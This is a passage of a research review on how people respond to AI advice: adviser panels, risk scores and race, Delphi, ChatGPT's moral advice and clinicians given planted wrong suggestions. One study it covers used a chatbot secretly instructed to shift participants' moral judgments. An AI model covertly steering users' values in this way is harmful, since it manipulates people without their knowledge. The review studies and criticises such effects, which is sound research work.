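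The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the case. Tsuchiya and Baba trained them on 500 earlier cases with recorded incomes, reoffending or dating choices, so the trees were much closer to outcome-trained than to consensus-trained systems. The researchers chose only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases (70%). A language model, GPT-4o, turned each tree's main reasons into a short written explanation.

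Participants were right 64% of the time on average before seeing any advice. On the income task, their average final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, their median final accuracy was 64% with one and 68% with three. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on either task, and the number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task. Since each adviser was right 70% of the time, the typical person on the dating task would have done better by always following a single adviser.

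Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer in a five-adviser panel.

| Task | Response to the majority | All five agreed | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Switched when the majority was right | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Income | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | 20% | 51% | 68% |
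| Reoffending | Switched when the majority was right | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Reoffending | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Dating | Switched when the majority was right | 63% | 43% | 24% |
| Dating | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | 44% | 62% | 67% |

When all five advisers were wrong on the income task, people abandoned a right answer about 80% of the time, though this figure rests on few cases because unanimous panels were usually right. Much of the deference to unanimous panels was therefore reasonable. If the advisers made their mistakes independently, a unanimous panel of five would be right about 99% of the time, a four-to-one majority 93% and a three-to-two majority only 70%. The real figures were probably lower, because trees trained on the same 500 cases tend to make the same mistakes. Participants who treated the five as independent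 would have overestimated the strength of the evidence, like the doctor in the cascade example who counts ten copied decisions as ten separate opinions.

A single dissenting adviser made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer when they disagreed with it. The switching rate fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task, from 65% to 42% on the dating task, and from 88% to 74% on the income task, though the last difference could be due to chance. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that one dissent can reduce the pressure to conform and recommend that designers show minority views.

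The five-adviser panels weaken the case for dissent as a protection. One dissent did not significantly increase the share of right answers that people kept on any task, and it made them more likely to reject good advice. On the reoffending task, participants who began by disagreeing with the majority reached the right answer 67% of the time after unanimous advice, but only 37% of the time after four-to-one advice.

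The three-adviser panels gave clearer results. With one dissenter on the panel, people kept a right answer against a wrong majority about twice as often or more than without one: 60% of the time instead of 21% on income, 75% instead of 42% on reoffending, and 65% instead of 32% on dating. But they also switched to a right majority much less often, for example 46% of the time instead of 90% on income. Among cases where people initially disagreed with the majority, final accuracy was slightly lower with a dissenter on all three tasks, though only the difference on income was statistically significant. The dissent seems to have made people more likely to keep their own answers without helping them judge when they should.

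Advice from a panel split three to two did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Participants also became less confident in their answers on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba plausibly attribute this to confusion, but cases that divide the advisers are also likely to be harder. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers randomly assigned the number of advisers but let the amount of agreement depend on the case. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the effects of dissent than about the effects of panel size.

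It is also uncertain whether participants felt social pressure or simply counted votes. Tsuchiya and Baba think both happened. One participant explained that after repeated disagreement "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", which is informational conformity. Others wrote that they felt pressed to go along, but the average pressure rating was below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every group. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. In a second experiment, another 88 participants saw three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. These additions did not significantly change how often people switched or how accurate they were. Most of the conformity was therefore probably informational.

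### A risk score and the race of the defendant

People may also depart from the same tool's estimates in different directions depending on whom the decision concerns. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 members of the American public to estimate the chance that defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant assessed 25 people from a pool of 500 real defendants, and a randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. The score came from an outcome-trained system fitted to records of released defendants. The system used their age, offence, previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, but not their race, which was included in the defendant profiles shown to participants.

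Participants predicted better with the score, wrongly rating 14.8% of the defendants who went on to comply as likely to violate their release, compared with 17.7% without it. The score alone misclassified only 10.1% of these defendants. Participants could not tell how accurate the score was on the cases they had seen, and those more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

Green and Chen measured influence with a version of the weight of advice. Participants who saw the score gave no first answer, so Green and Chen used the average estimate from people who did not see it instead. The average influence was 0.61, meaning that people moved 61% of the way from the unaided estimate to the score. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about the same for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54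 for white defendants. Estimated risk rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small practical difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

The departures from the score show a larger difference between Black and white defendants. Participants matched the score exactly in 40.8% of their predictions for each group. But they went above it in 30.0% of predictions for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants, and below it in 29.2% and 37.2%, respectively. An institution that recorded only how often people departed from the score would find no difference between the two groups. When Green and Chen accounted for other facts about the defendants, race was no longer significantly associated with the departures. Participants had raised their estimates for defendants with more previous arrests, convictions and missed court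 dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included this history, so participants were counting it twice. To avoid this, people who depart from a tool's advice need to know what it has already considered, as well as what it has missed.

### When disagreeing takes extra work

In the models of the previous section, people follow advice partly because they fear being wrong after going against it. Beck and colleagues tested a more ordinary reason, the effort of correcting a suggestion. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants read that each figure came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared all the suggestions by hand and inserted realistic errors, so the experiment did not involve a tool trained on past checkers' decisions. The correct answers came from an earlier two-step check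 by experts.

Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the correct value. The extra work led them to miss more errors but also to reject fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% in the group with the extra work and 66% in the other, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. In a job where missing an error does much more harm than questioning a correct figure, the same requirement would be damaging even if accuracy stayed level.

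Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, but this made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the next seven. If participants had shown algorithm aversion, they would have been expected to reject more suggestions after seeing three errors. Perhaps they did not because they had to notice the errors themselves, and many may have missed them. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Only 21% accepted the suggestion for one table, which was correct for a technical reason.

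People's attitudes mattered more than the order of the suggestions. Those who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors and were less accurate. Because Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

### Stakes, accountability and knowledge of the training data

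Random assignment lets researchers show that a score, a larger panel or an extra step changed what people did, but it is harder to tell how much the same change would matter at work. Participants in these newer experiments were mostly members of the public who spent less than an hour on the task, and a mistake cost them at most a small bonus. Even at these low stakes, money had mixed effects. Franzen and Mader found that paying for correct answers reduced errors on Asch's lines from 33% to 25%, whereas a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Clinicians have training and knowledge that these participants lacked, and a later section covers how they respond to wrong advice.

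The participants who received advice from software also had no manager, court or patient to answer to, so the institutional form of recommendation dependence, in which people fear the consequences of a mistake made against the tool's advice, was unlikely to arise. If people in a laboratory abandon right answers on software's advice without that fear, professionals who face consequences might do so more often. But they might also check the advice more carefully, because they would have to defend a mistake made by following it.

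The experiments provide little evidence on whether people treat consensus-trained and outcome-trained systems differently. Logg and colleagues varied whether participants thought advice came from an algorithm or a person. Tsuchiya and Baba, Green and Chen, and Beck and colleagues did not vary what participants learned about a tool's training. A direct test would give all participants the same advice on the same cases, but tell half the participants that the tool was trained on experts' past verdicts and the other half that it was trained on how past cases turned out. The test should include cases where a colleague agrees with the tool. That agreement is weaker confirmation if the tool learned from people with the same training as the colleague, and participants who understand this should be more willing to depart from the advice when they have a good reason of their own.

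## Experiments on moral judgment

The researchers in the previous section could check their participants' answers against the length of a line or a defendant's record. Moral questions usually have no such check. If someone says it is wrong to kill one person to save five, no later event will show whether she was right. Experiments on moral advice therefore measure how much people's answers differ depending on the advice they receive. These differences don't necessarily show error, because a person who changes her mind may have given in to pressure or heard a better argument. But if advice persuades some people that an act is right and opposite advice persuades others that it is wrong, some of them must have moved away from the better view, whichever that is.

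### Delphi and its critics

Delphi is the clearest example of a consensus-trained system for moral questions. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021. As Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they took a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million examples of moral judgments about everyday situations, all based on the work of crowd workers. Delphi replies to users that "helping a friend" is good and "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad.

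Delphi's answers matched the crowd workers' labels on 92.8% of examples held back from training. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of those workers were educated white Americans, so the figure measures how well Delphi predicts that group's opinions. The 1.7 million examples also represent far fewer separate opinions. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that the developers compiled them semi-automatically from five existing datasets, often turning one judgment into several differently worded examples. One of the datasets deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

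Delphi made some mistakes that its crowd workers would never have endorsed, such as calling genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and that a disclaimer appeared on the website within days of its launch.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raise an objection that would apply even if Delphi predicted its crowd workers' judgments perfectly. Averaging many people's guesses about the weight of an ox works well because the ox has a true weight that we can check. They argue that treating morality the same way is a category error. The average moral judgment often reflects the majority or the status quo, which in the past included acceptance of slavery and in parts of Europe still includes hostility to Roma people. Societies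 change such views through disagreement and debate, whereas a model of existing opinion only predicts the views people already hold. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the critique, calls such models dangerous because they close off debate. It also rejects the developers' description of Delphi as purely descriptive, since calling an act wrong means saying that people ought not to do it.

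Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which is meant to report what people in many countries believe, not to persuade anyone to agree. They said they did not endorse using Delphi to make decisions, and accepted that people might wrongly treat it as a moral authority. They also agreed that a model of popular opinion needs to be corrected using general principles of justice, an idea they took from the philosopher John Rawls.

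The comparison with a survey is not very convincing, because a survey shows how many people disagree, while Delphi gives a single verdict. Jiang and colleagues also cite research showing that people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people avoid it. Even an accurate report of majority opinion could therefore change what people think is right. For an improved version, Delphi+, the developers asked at least three people to check each of about 78,000 extra questions and kept their conflicting answers in the training data. This preserves some of the disagreement inside the model, but users still get one answer to each question.

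Three claims are at issue in this debate: that advice changes people's moral answers, that it has more influence when it comes with reasons, and that advice based on a consensus leads people with minority views to abandon them. The third is the most specific to tools like Delphi. Neither side tested any of these claims on Delphi's users, but other researchers have since run experiments with chatbots.

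### Contradictory advice about sacrificing one person

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several ways whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Such inconsistent advice cannot reflect a consensus, so the experiment is about moral advice in general.

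The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents and showed each one of ChatGPT's answers, followed by one of two dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

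Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* that the advice significantly changed answers to both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, among people who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% said it was right to push the stranger if the advice favoured pushing, and 25% if it opposed it. When the same advice was attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%.

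In the 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without advice. This figure alone does not show that people underestimated the advice's influence, because the gap of 38 percentage points between the two groups could arise if the advice changed only about a fifth of the answers. However, the answers people said they would have given without advice still differed according to the advice they had read. This is better evidence that they underestimated its influence, because the difference would have disappeared if they had been able to discount it.

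The 2023 analysis covers only the 767 people (41%) who later correctly identified both their adviser and its advice. People who ignored the advice were probably more likely to fail this check, so the effect on everyone who saw the advice may have been smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show which of the two answers changed people's minds.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included a group in Japan that received no advice. Of its 111 members, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 22.5% in the bridge dilemma. Another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four decisions, including these two. GPT-4's advice moved answers to the switch dilemma in both directions but did not significantly change answers to the bridge dilemma. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may have little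 effect on decisions driven by strong negative emotions. That would not explain the large effect on Americans facing the same dilemma. The country, the wording of the advice and the American study's exclusion of people who failed the check could each have contributed to the difference, and these two experiments cannot separate their effects.

### Whether reasons make advice more influential

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues ran another experiment with the bridge dilemma for their 2025 paper. They used one of ChatGPT's answers in favour of pushing and one against, and deleted the supporting argument for half of the participants. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people who passed the same kind of check said it was right to push the stranger.

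| Named adviser | Reasons given | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

Neither the reasons nor the adviser's identity significantly affected how often participants followed the advice. Participants did rate the advice as more plausible when it included reasons, and they considered ChatGPT a lesser moral authority than the moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any advice as an escape from a painful choice and find justifications for following it afterwards. That fits the results, but the researchers did not measure whether people felt relieved. Some participants may have had no firm opinion and taken the advice as a hint about the expected answer.

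The experiment tested only one short argument on each side, both written by an early version of ChatGPT, so a better argument might have had more effect. ChatGPT also wrote the answers attributed to the moral adviser, so the comparison shows how people respond to the adviser's label. Real human advisers might have given better or worse advice.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about reasons. They adapted Asch's method to moral questions, with 165 participants in Russia and 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six confederates, who gave identical scripted answers aloud. The participant answered fifth of the seven and also wrote an answer on a private form. Two other groups believed they were hearing an AI system, but a hidden operator was playing recorded messages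 in a synthetic voice. For one of these groups, the messages included a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group answered without any influence.

The paper reports that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six human confederates did, and more than the AI that gave none. This conclusion depends on an index of how far each participant's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, with a smaller distance treated as more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 with the human confederates, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not.

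That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the experiment. According to the paper, the predicted answers came from the control group, and the confederates and the AI opposed those answers. Suppose the control group gave an action an average rating of 2 out of 5, while the confederates rated it 5. A participant who ignored the confederates and chose 2 would have a distance of 0, which counts as complete conformity on the index. One who gave in and chose 5 would have a distance of 3 and appear independent. If the description is correct, the results mean the opposite of the paper's conclusion, and the AI that gave no reasons moved people furthest from the control group's answers.

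The predicted answers may actually have been the scripted ones, in which case the paper's conclusion would follow. The interviews provide some support for that conclusion, since people who heard the AI without reasons tended to dismiss it as poorly trained, but the paper includes them only as illustrations. It also defines a simpler measure, the share of dilemmas on which participants agreed with a scripted answer that went against the norm, but does not report the results. Without those results, the study is not good evidence that reasons add to the influence of advice.

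Another result, the difference between spoken and written answers, does not depend on the index. In the group with human confederates, 56% of people's spoken answers differed from their written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without them. Much of the spoken agreement with the confederates was therefore probably normative conformity. One participant who heard the AI explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The low figures for the AI groups do not show that the AI persuaded anyone, because people who ignored it would also have given the same answer aloud and in writing.

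### Ratings two weeks after a conversation

Participants in those experiments read or heard fixed advice, but in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued with the participants. The researchers recruited 54 young people through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. The remaining 53 rated the immorality of eight acts on a scale from 1 to 9. One of the acts was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class.

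Participants spent five minutes discussing each of four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgment. The chatbot tried to make them more lenient if they had rated the act above 5 and stricter if they had rated it below 5. If they had rated it exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. After rating each of the other four acts, they talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

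| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale, except when their first rating was exactly 5. Their ratings might have moved that way without the chatbot, because people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. The control average in the table would not show this effect, because high ratings moving down would offset low ratings moving up.

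Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the control ratings above 5 from those below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings of the discussed acts had changed significantly more than ratings of control acts with similar starting ratings. The immediate effect therefore seems real, although thinking about an act for five minutes might have changed some ratings without any persuasion.

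The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly on their own, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed. The paper does not report how the total change from the first rating to the last differed between discussed and control acts with similar starting points, which would show how much of the chatbot's effect remained. It also found little consistent change in how severely participants wanted to punish the people in the scenarios, so "moral values" in its title is a broad description of what changed.

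Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from these ratings that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but participants could have noticed it and still liked the chatbot.

### Whether consensus advice suppresses minority views

These experiments provide good evidence that advice can change people's answers to moral questions, at least for a short time. They provide much less evidence about whether a tool like Delphi would make dissenters give up their views, because most of the advice did not represent a majority opinion.

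The largest effects may have been away from the majority view, which is that pushing the stranger off the bridge is wrong. In the 2025 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, between 70% and 78% of people approved of pushing after advice to push, and between 18% and 27% approved after advice not to. The lower range is close to the 22.5% who approved without advice in Japan. If Americans would have answered similarly without advice, nearly all of the movement was toward approval.

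A similar pattern appeared when Ikeda asked people to choose between a female surgeon with 30 years of experience and a male surgeon with 20. Without advice, 78% chose the woman. Advice to choose her made little difference, while advice to choose the man increased the share who chose him. Ikeda interprets this as advice reinforcing a stereotype. The result may also have arisen because most people already favoured the woman, so advice to choose her could change few decisions.

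The claim about minority views concerns the few people who dissented to begin with. Because they are few, the average judgment may barely change even if they all give in. To test the claim, researchers need to know what each person thought beforehand, and the trolley experiments did not measure this.

The chatbot's arguments in Teng and colleagues' experiment came closer to the pressure that a consensus might exert. The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated close to the middle of the scale on average, so pushing participants towards the middle also pushed them roughly towards average opinion. Among the 26 people who experienced both kinds of persuasion, the gap between their high and low ratings narrowed from 4.3 points to 2.7 immediately after the conversations. Some of this narrowing may be regression to the mean. Participants heard arguments but did not learn what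 other people thought, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to a verdict presented as the view of most people or most experts.

### Moral deskilling

Even consistently good advice might do harm if people stopped practising moral judgment. Moral deskilling is the idea that people who hand over difficult moral decisions gradually become worse at noticing what is at stake, weighing it and defending a conclusion. Media Evolution's essay *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* explores a future in which people willingly put AI advisers in charge of such choices. Talat and colleagues' argument suggests that society could suffer too. If moral progress depends on people challenging accepted views, a population with less practice at doing so will take longer to correct its mistakes.

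The opposing view is that advice can expose people to better reasons than they would have thought of alone. People already consult friends, religious leaders and books, and Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* raises the possibility of AI becoming a similar guide. One person Venerina and colleagues interviewed had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position. Thinking about that new consideration was a form of moral practice.

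The two sides disagree partly about whether people use the reasons they receive. The 2025 experiment by Krügel and colleagues supports the worry that they don't, since participants followed advice just as often when it came without reasons. But the participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary case. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home has more reason to examine an adviser's arguments, and can ask for opposing ones, as Krügel and colleagues recommended in 2023.

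None of these experiments measured deskilling, which is a loss of ability over time. Teng and colleagues questioned people two weeks later without a chatbot, but they asked about the same eight acts. This shows whether people's opinions lasted, but not whether they had become worse at forming them. Detecting deskilling would require new cases and a way to assess people's reasoning without assuming that one verdict is correct, such as counting how many relevant considerations they notice without help.

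## Experiments with clinicians given wrong advice

Many medical cases have an agreed answer, which moral questions seldom do, so researchers can give clinicians advice they know to be wrong and see how many accept it. In the standard design, clinicians diagnose a series of scans, photographs or written cases with help from a tool, which may be real or invented. The researchers make sure the advice is wrong on some cases, without saying which, and compare the clinicians' accuracy on those cases with the rest.

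That comparison can mislead. Suppose that clinicians are right 80% of the time after right advice and 40% of the time after wrong advice. If they would have been right 45% of the time on their own, the wrong advice did little damage, and most of the gap comes from the help that right advice gave. If they would have been right 75% of the time on their own, most of the gap is damage. Experiments that also record unaided answers can separate the two. They also allow a rough estimate of the tool's overall effect. If right advice raises accuracy by *g* percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by *h*, and the advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases, accuracy changes by

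(1 − *e*)·*g* − *e*·*h*.

The tool improves accuracy as long as *e* is smaller than *g* ÷ (*g* + *h*).

Clinicians' unaided answers also matter when counting cases of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast images, counted any answer that matched the tool's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the doctor would have given the same answer without the tool.

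### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after a breast scan. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The system was simulated, so it had not been trained on past readings or outcomes. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

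| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, and Dratsch was surprised that the suggestions misled them too. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience made a difference mainly when the suggestions were wrong. The size of that difference is uncertain because the most experienced group had only five radiologists.

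The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so it cannot show how much of each fall in accuracy came from wrong suggestions doing harm rather than right ones helping. The radiologists did not always follow the tool's suggestions. Even when the suggestion was right, the inexperienced group chose a wrong category about a fifth of the time. If the percentages describe the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right on about 62% of them and the very experienced group on about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%.

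Choosing the wrong category also differs from missing a cancer. Dratsch and colleagues found the clearest effect of inexperience where the tool suggested a category that was too high, an error more likely to lead to unnecessary tests. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a newer experiment on the opposite error. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these cases less often and for less time. This is good evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, because the readers searched less thoroughly rather than examining the images as usual and then deferring to the AI.

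### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

A chatbot can give a doctor its reasoning along with a diagnosis, and the doctor can choose whether to ask for this advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Lahore University of Management Sciences sponsored the trial, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI answers critically.

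Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

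The doctors with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top-ranked diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the effect of the flawed recommendations, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group scored about 23 points lower on the altered ones. Consulting the chatbot was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

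Twenty hours of training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because every participant had received it. There was also no group without the chatbot, so the 14 points again combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. An earlier trial, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion*, suggests that this help may be small. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. If the doctors in Pakistan also gained little from correct advice, most of their 14-point gap was harm from wrong advice. This is only a guess, because the cases and participants differed between the trials. The Lahore group went on to test a prompt meant to reduce the effect, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic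 Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A later section covers that test with the other experiments on design.

### Whether experience protects

The mammography experiment suggests that experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better. Three experiments that recorded unaided answers give a more mixed picture.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (weak bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Developers usually train such software on scans marked by specialists, which would make it a consensus-trained system, though the paper refers to an earlier publication for the training details. The researchers picked 20 scans from a clinic that used the software. It had raised at least one false alarm on half of them, so the researchers did not have to invent errors. Nine radiologists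 read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart.

The three least experienced readers had at most a year of experience in neuroradiology. They rated the places that the software falsely flagged as "certainly normal" in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software, compared with 9 times without it. The three board-certified radiologists in the middle group went from 18 "certainly normal" ratings to 14 with the software, a difference that could easily be chance. The three specialist neuroradiologists gave 19 such ratings both with and without it.

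The least experienced readers also gained most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups were already finding nearly all the aneurysms. The juniors' specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readings this could have been chance. Most of the readers thought a missed aneurysm was much worse than a false alarm, and if so, the juniors were probably better off with the tool. A later section uses long-run studies to consider whether they would learn to find aneurysms without it.

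Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled by legal risk to follow up a flagged finding they doubted. This pressure would not have shown up in the experiment's ratings of how likely an aneurysm was, so the senior readers' resistance to wrong advice may not carry over fully to what they order for patients.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, ran a larger experiment in Sweden. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people, mostly doctors training in general practice, with some qualified general practitioners and medical students. Participants decided whether each ear was normal, had an acute infection or had fluid behind the eardrum, then saw the same pictures again with probabilities from an AI that one of the researchers had made up. The AI favoured the wrong diagnosis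 for three of the pictures.

Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The table shows how it changed on the two kinds of picture.

| Clinical experience | 18 pictures with right advice | 3 pictures with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |
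| Everyone | 67% → 83% | 41% → 25% |

The most experienced doctors lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on the pictures with wrong advice, slightly more than any other group, though they remained the most accurate. This contradicts Hedman and colleagues' conclusion that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors. Their conclusion seems to rest on an index of automation bias, which was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.2 overall. They treat values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. Judging by the paper's counts, the index divides the number of right answers that people gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept (174 ÷ 148 for the whole sample). A value of 0.9 therefore means that the most experienced doctors gave up nearly half of the right answers they had started with.

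The result comes from only three pictures, and these were harder than the others even without advice. Participants also saw every picture without advice first, and no group repeated the test without the AI, so some answers might have changed anyway. Neither problem is a reason to think that experience protected anyone.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the opposite behaviour. In an online task, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant by placing a slider on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw a simulated AI's rating next to their own and could move the slider. The researchers had made the AI wrong on 5 randomly chosen lesions, and told the dermatologists that it was right about 80% of the time.

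The dermatologists rarely changed their answers in response to the AI. When they had started with a right answer and the AI was wrong, they abandoned it in 82 of 569 cases (14%), compared with 54% among Hedman and colleagues' participants. But when they had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they corrected it in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Ignoring good advice therefore led to far more errors than following bad advice did. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, while accepting the AI's answer every time would have given them 79%.

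The scoring exaggerates this somewhat. Küper and colleagues counted any slider position close to the middle as a wrong answer, so some of the errors were expressions of doubt. Within the group, participants with more experience relied slightly less on the AI, but dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained about as little accuracy from it as those with less.

Another study of skin disease also found little sign that clinicians deferred to AI. Wrong advice did not mislead primary care providers, but lay people tended to defer to the AI whether it was right or wrong, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science.

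Years in practice cannot explain all these differences. The Swedish doctors with at least 11 years' experience gave up nearly half of their right answers, while the German dermatologists gave up a seventh of theirs. Specialist knowledge is one likely reason. A dermatologist looks at skin lesions every day, whereas a general practitioner with a long career may still be unsure about eardrums. Hedman and colleagues point out that years of clinical work need not mean experience with this diagnosis. The neuroradiologists who resisted the false alarms were also working within their own specialty. But so were the mammography readers, if their experience was in breast imaging, and even the best of them did badly.

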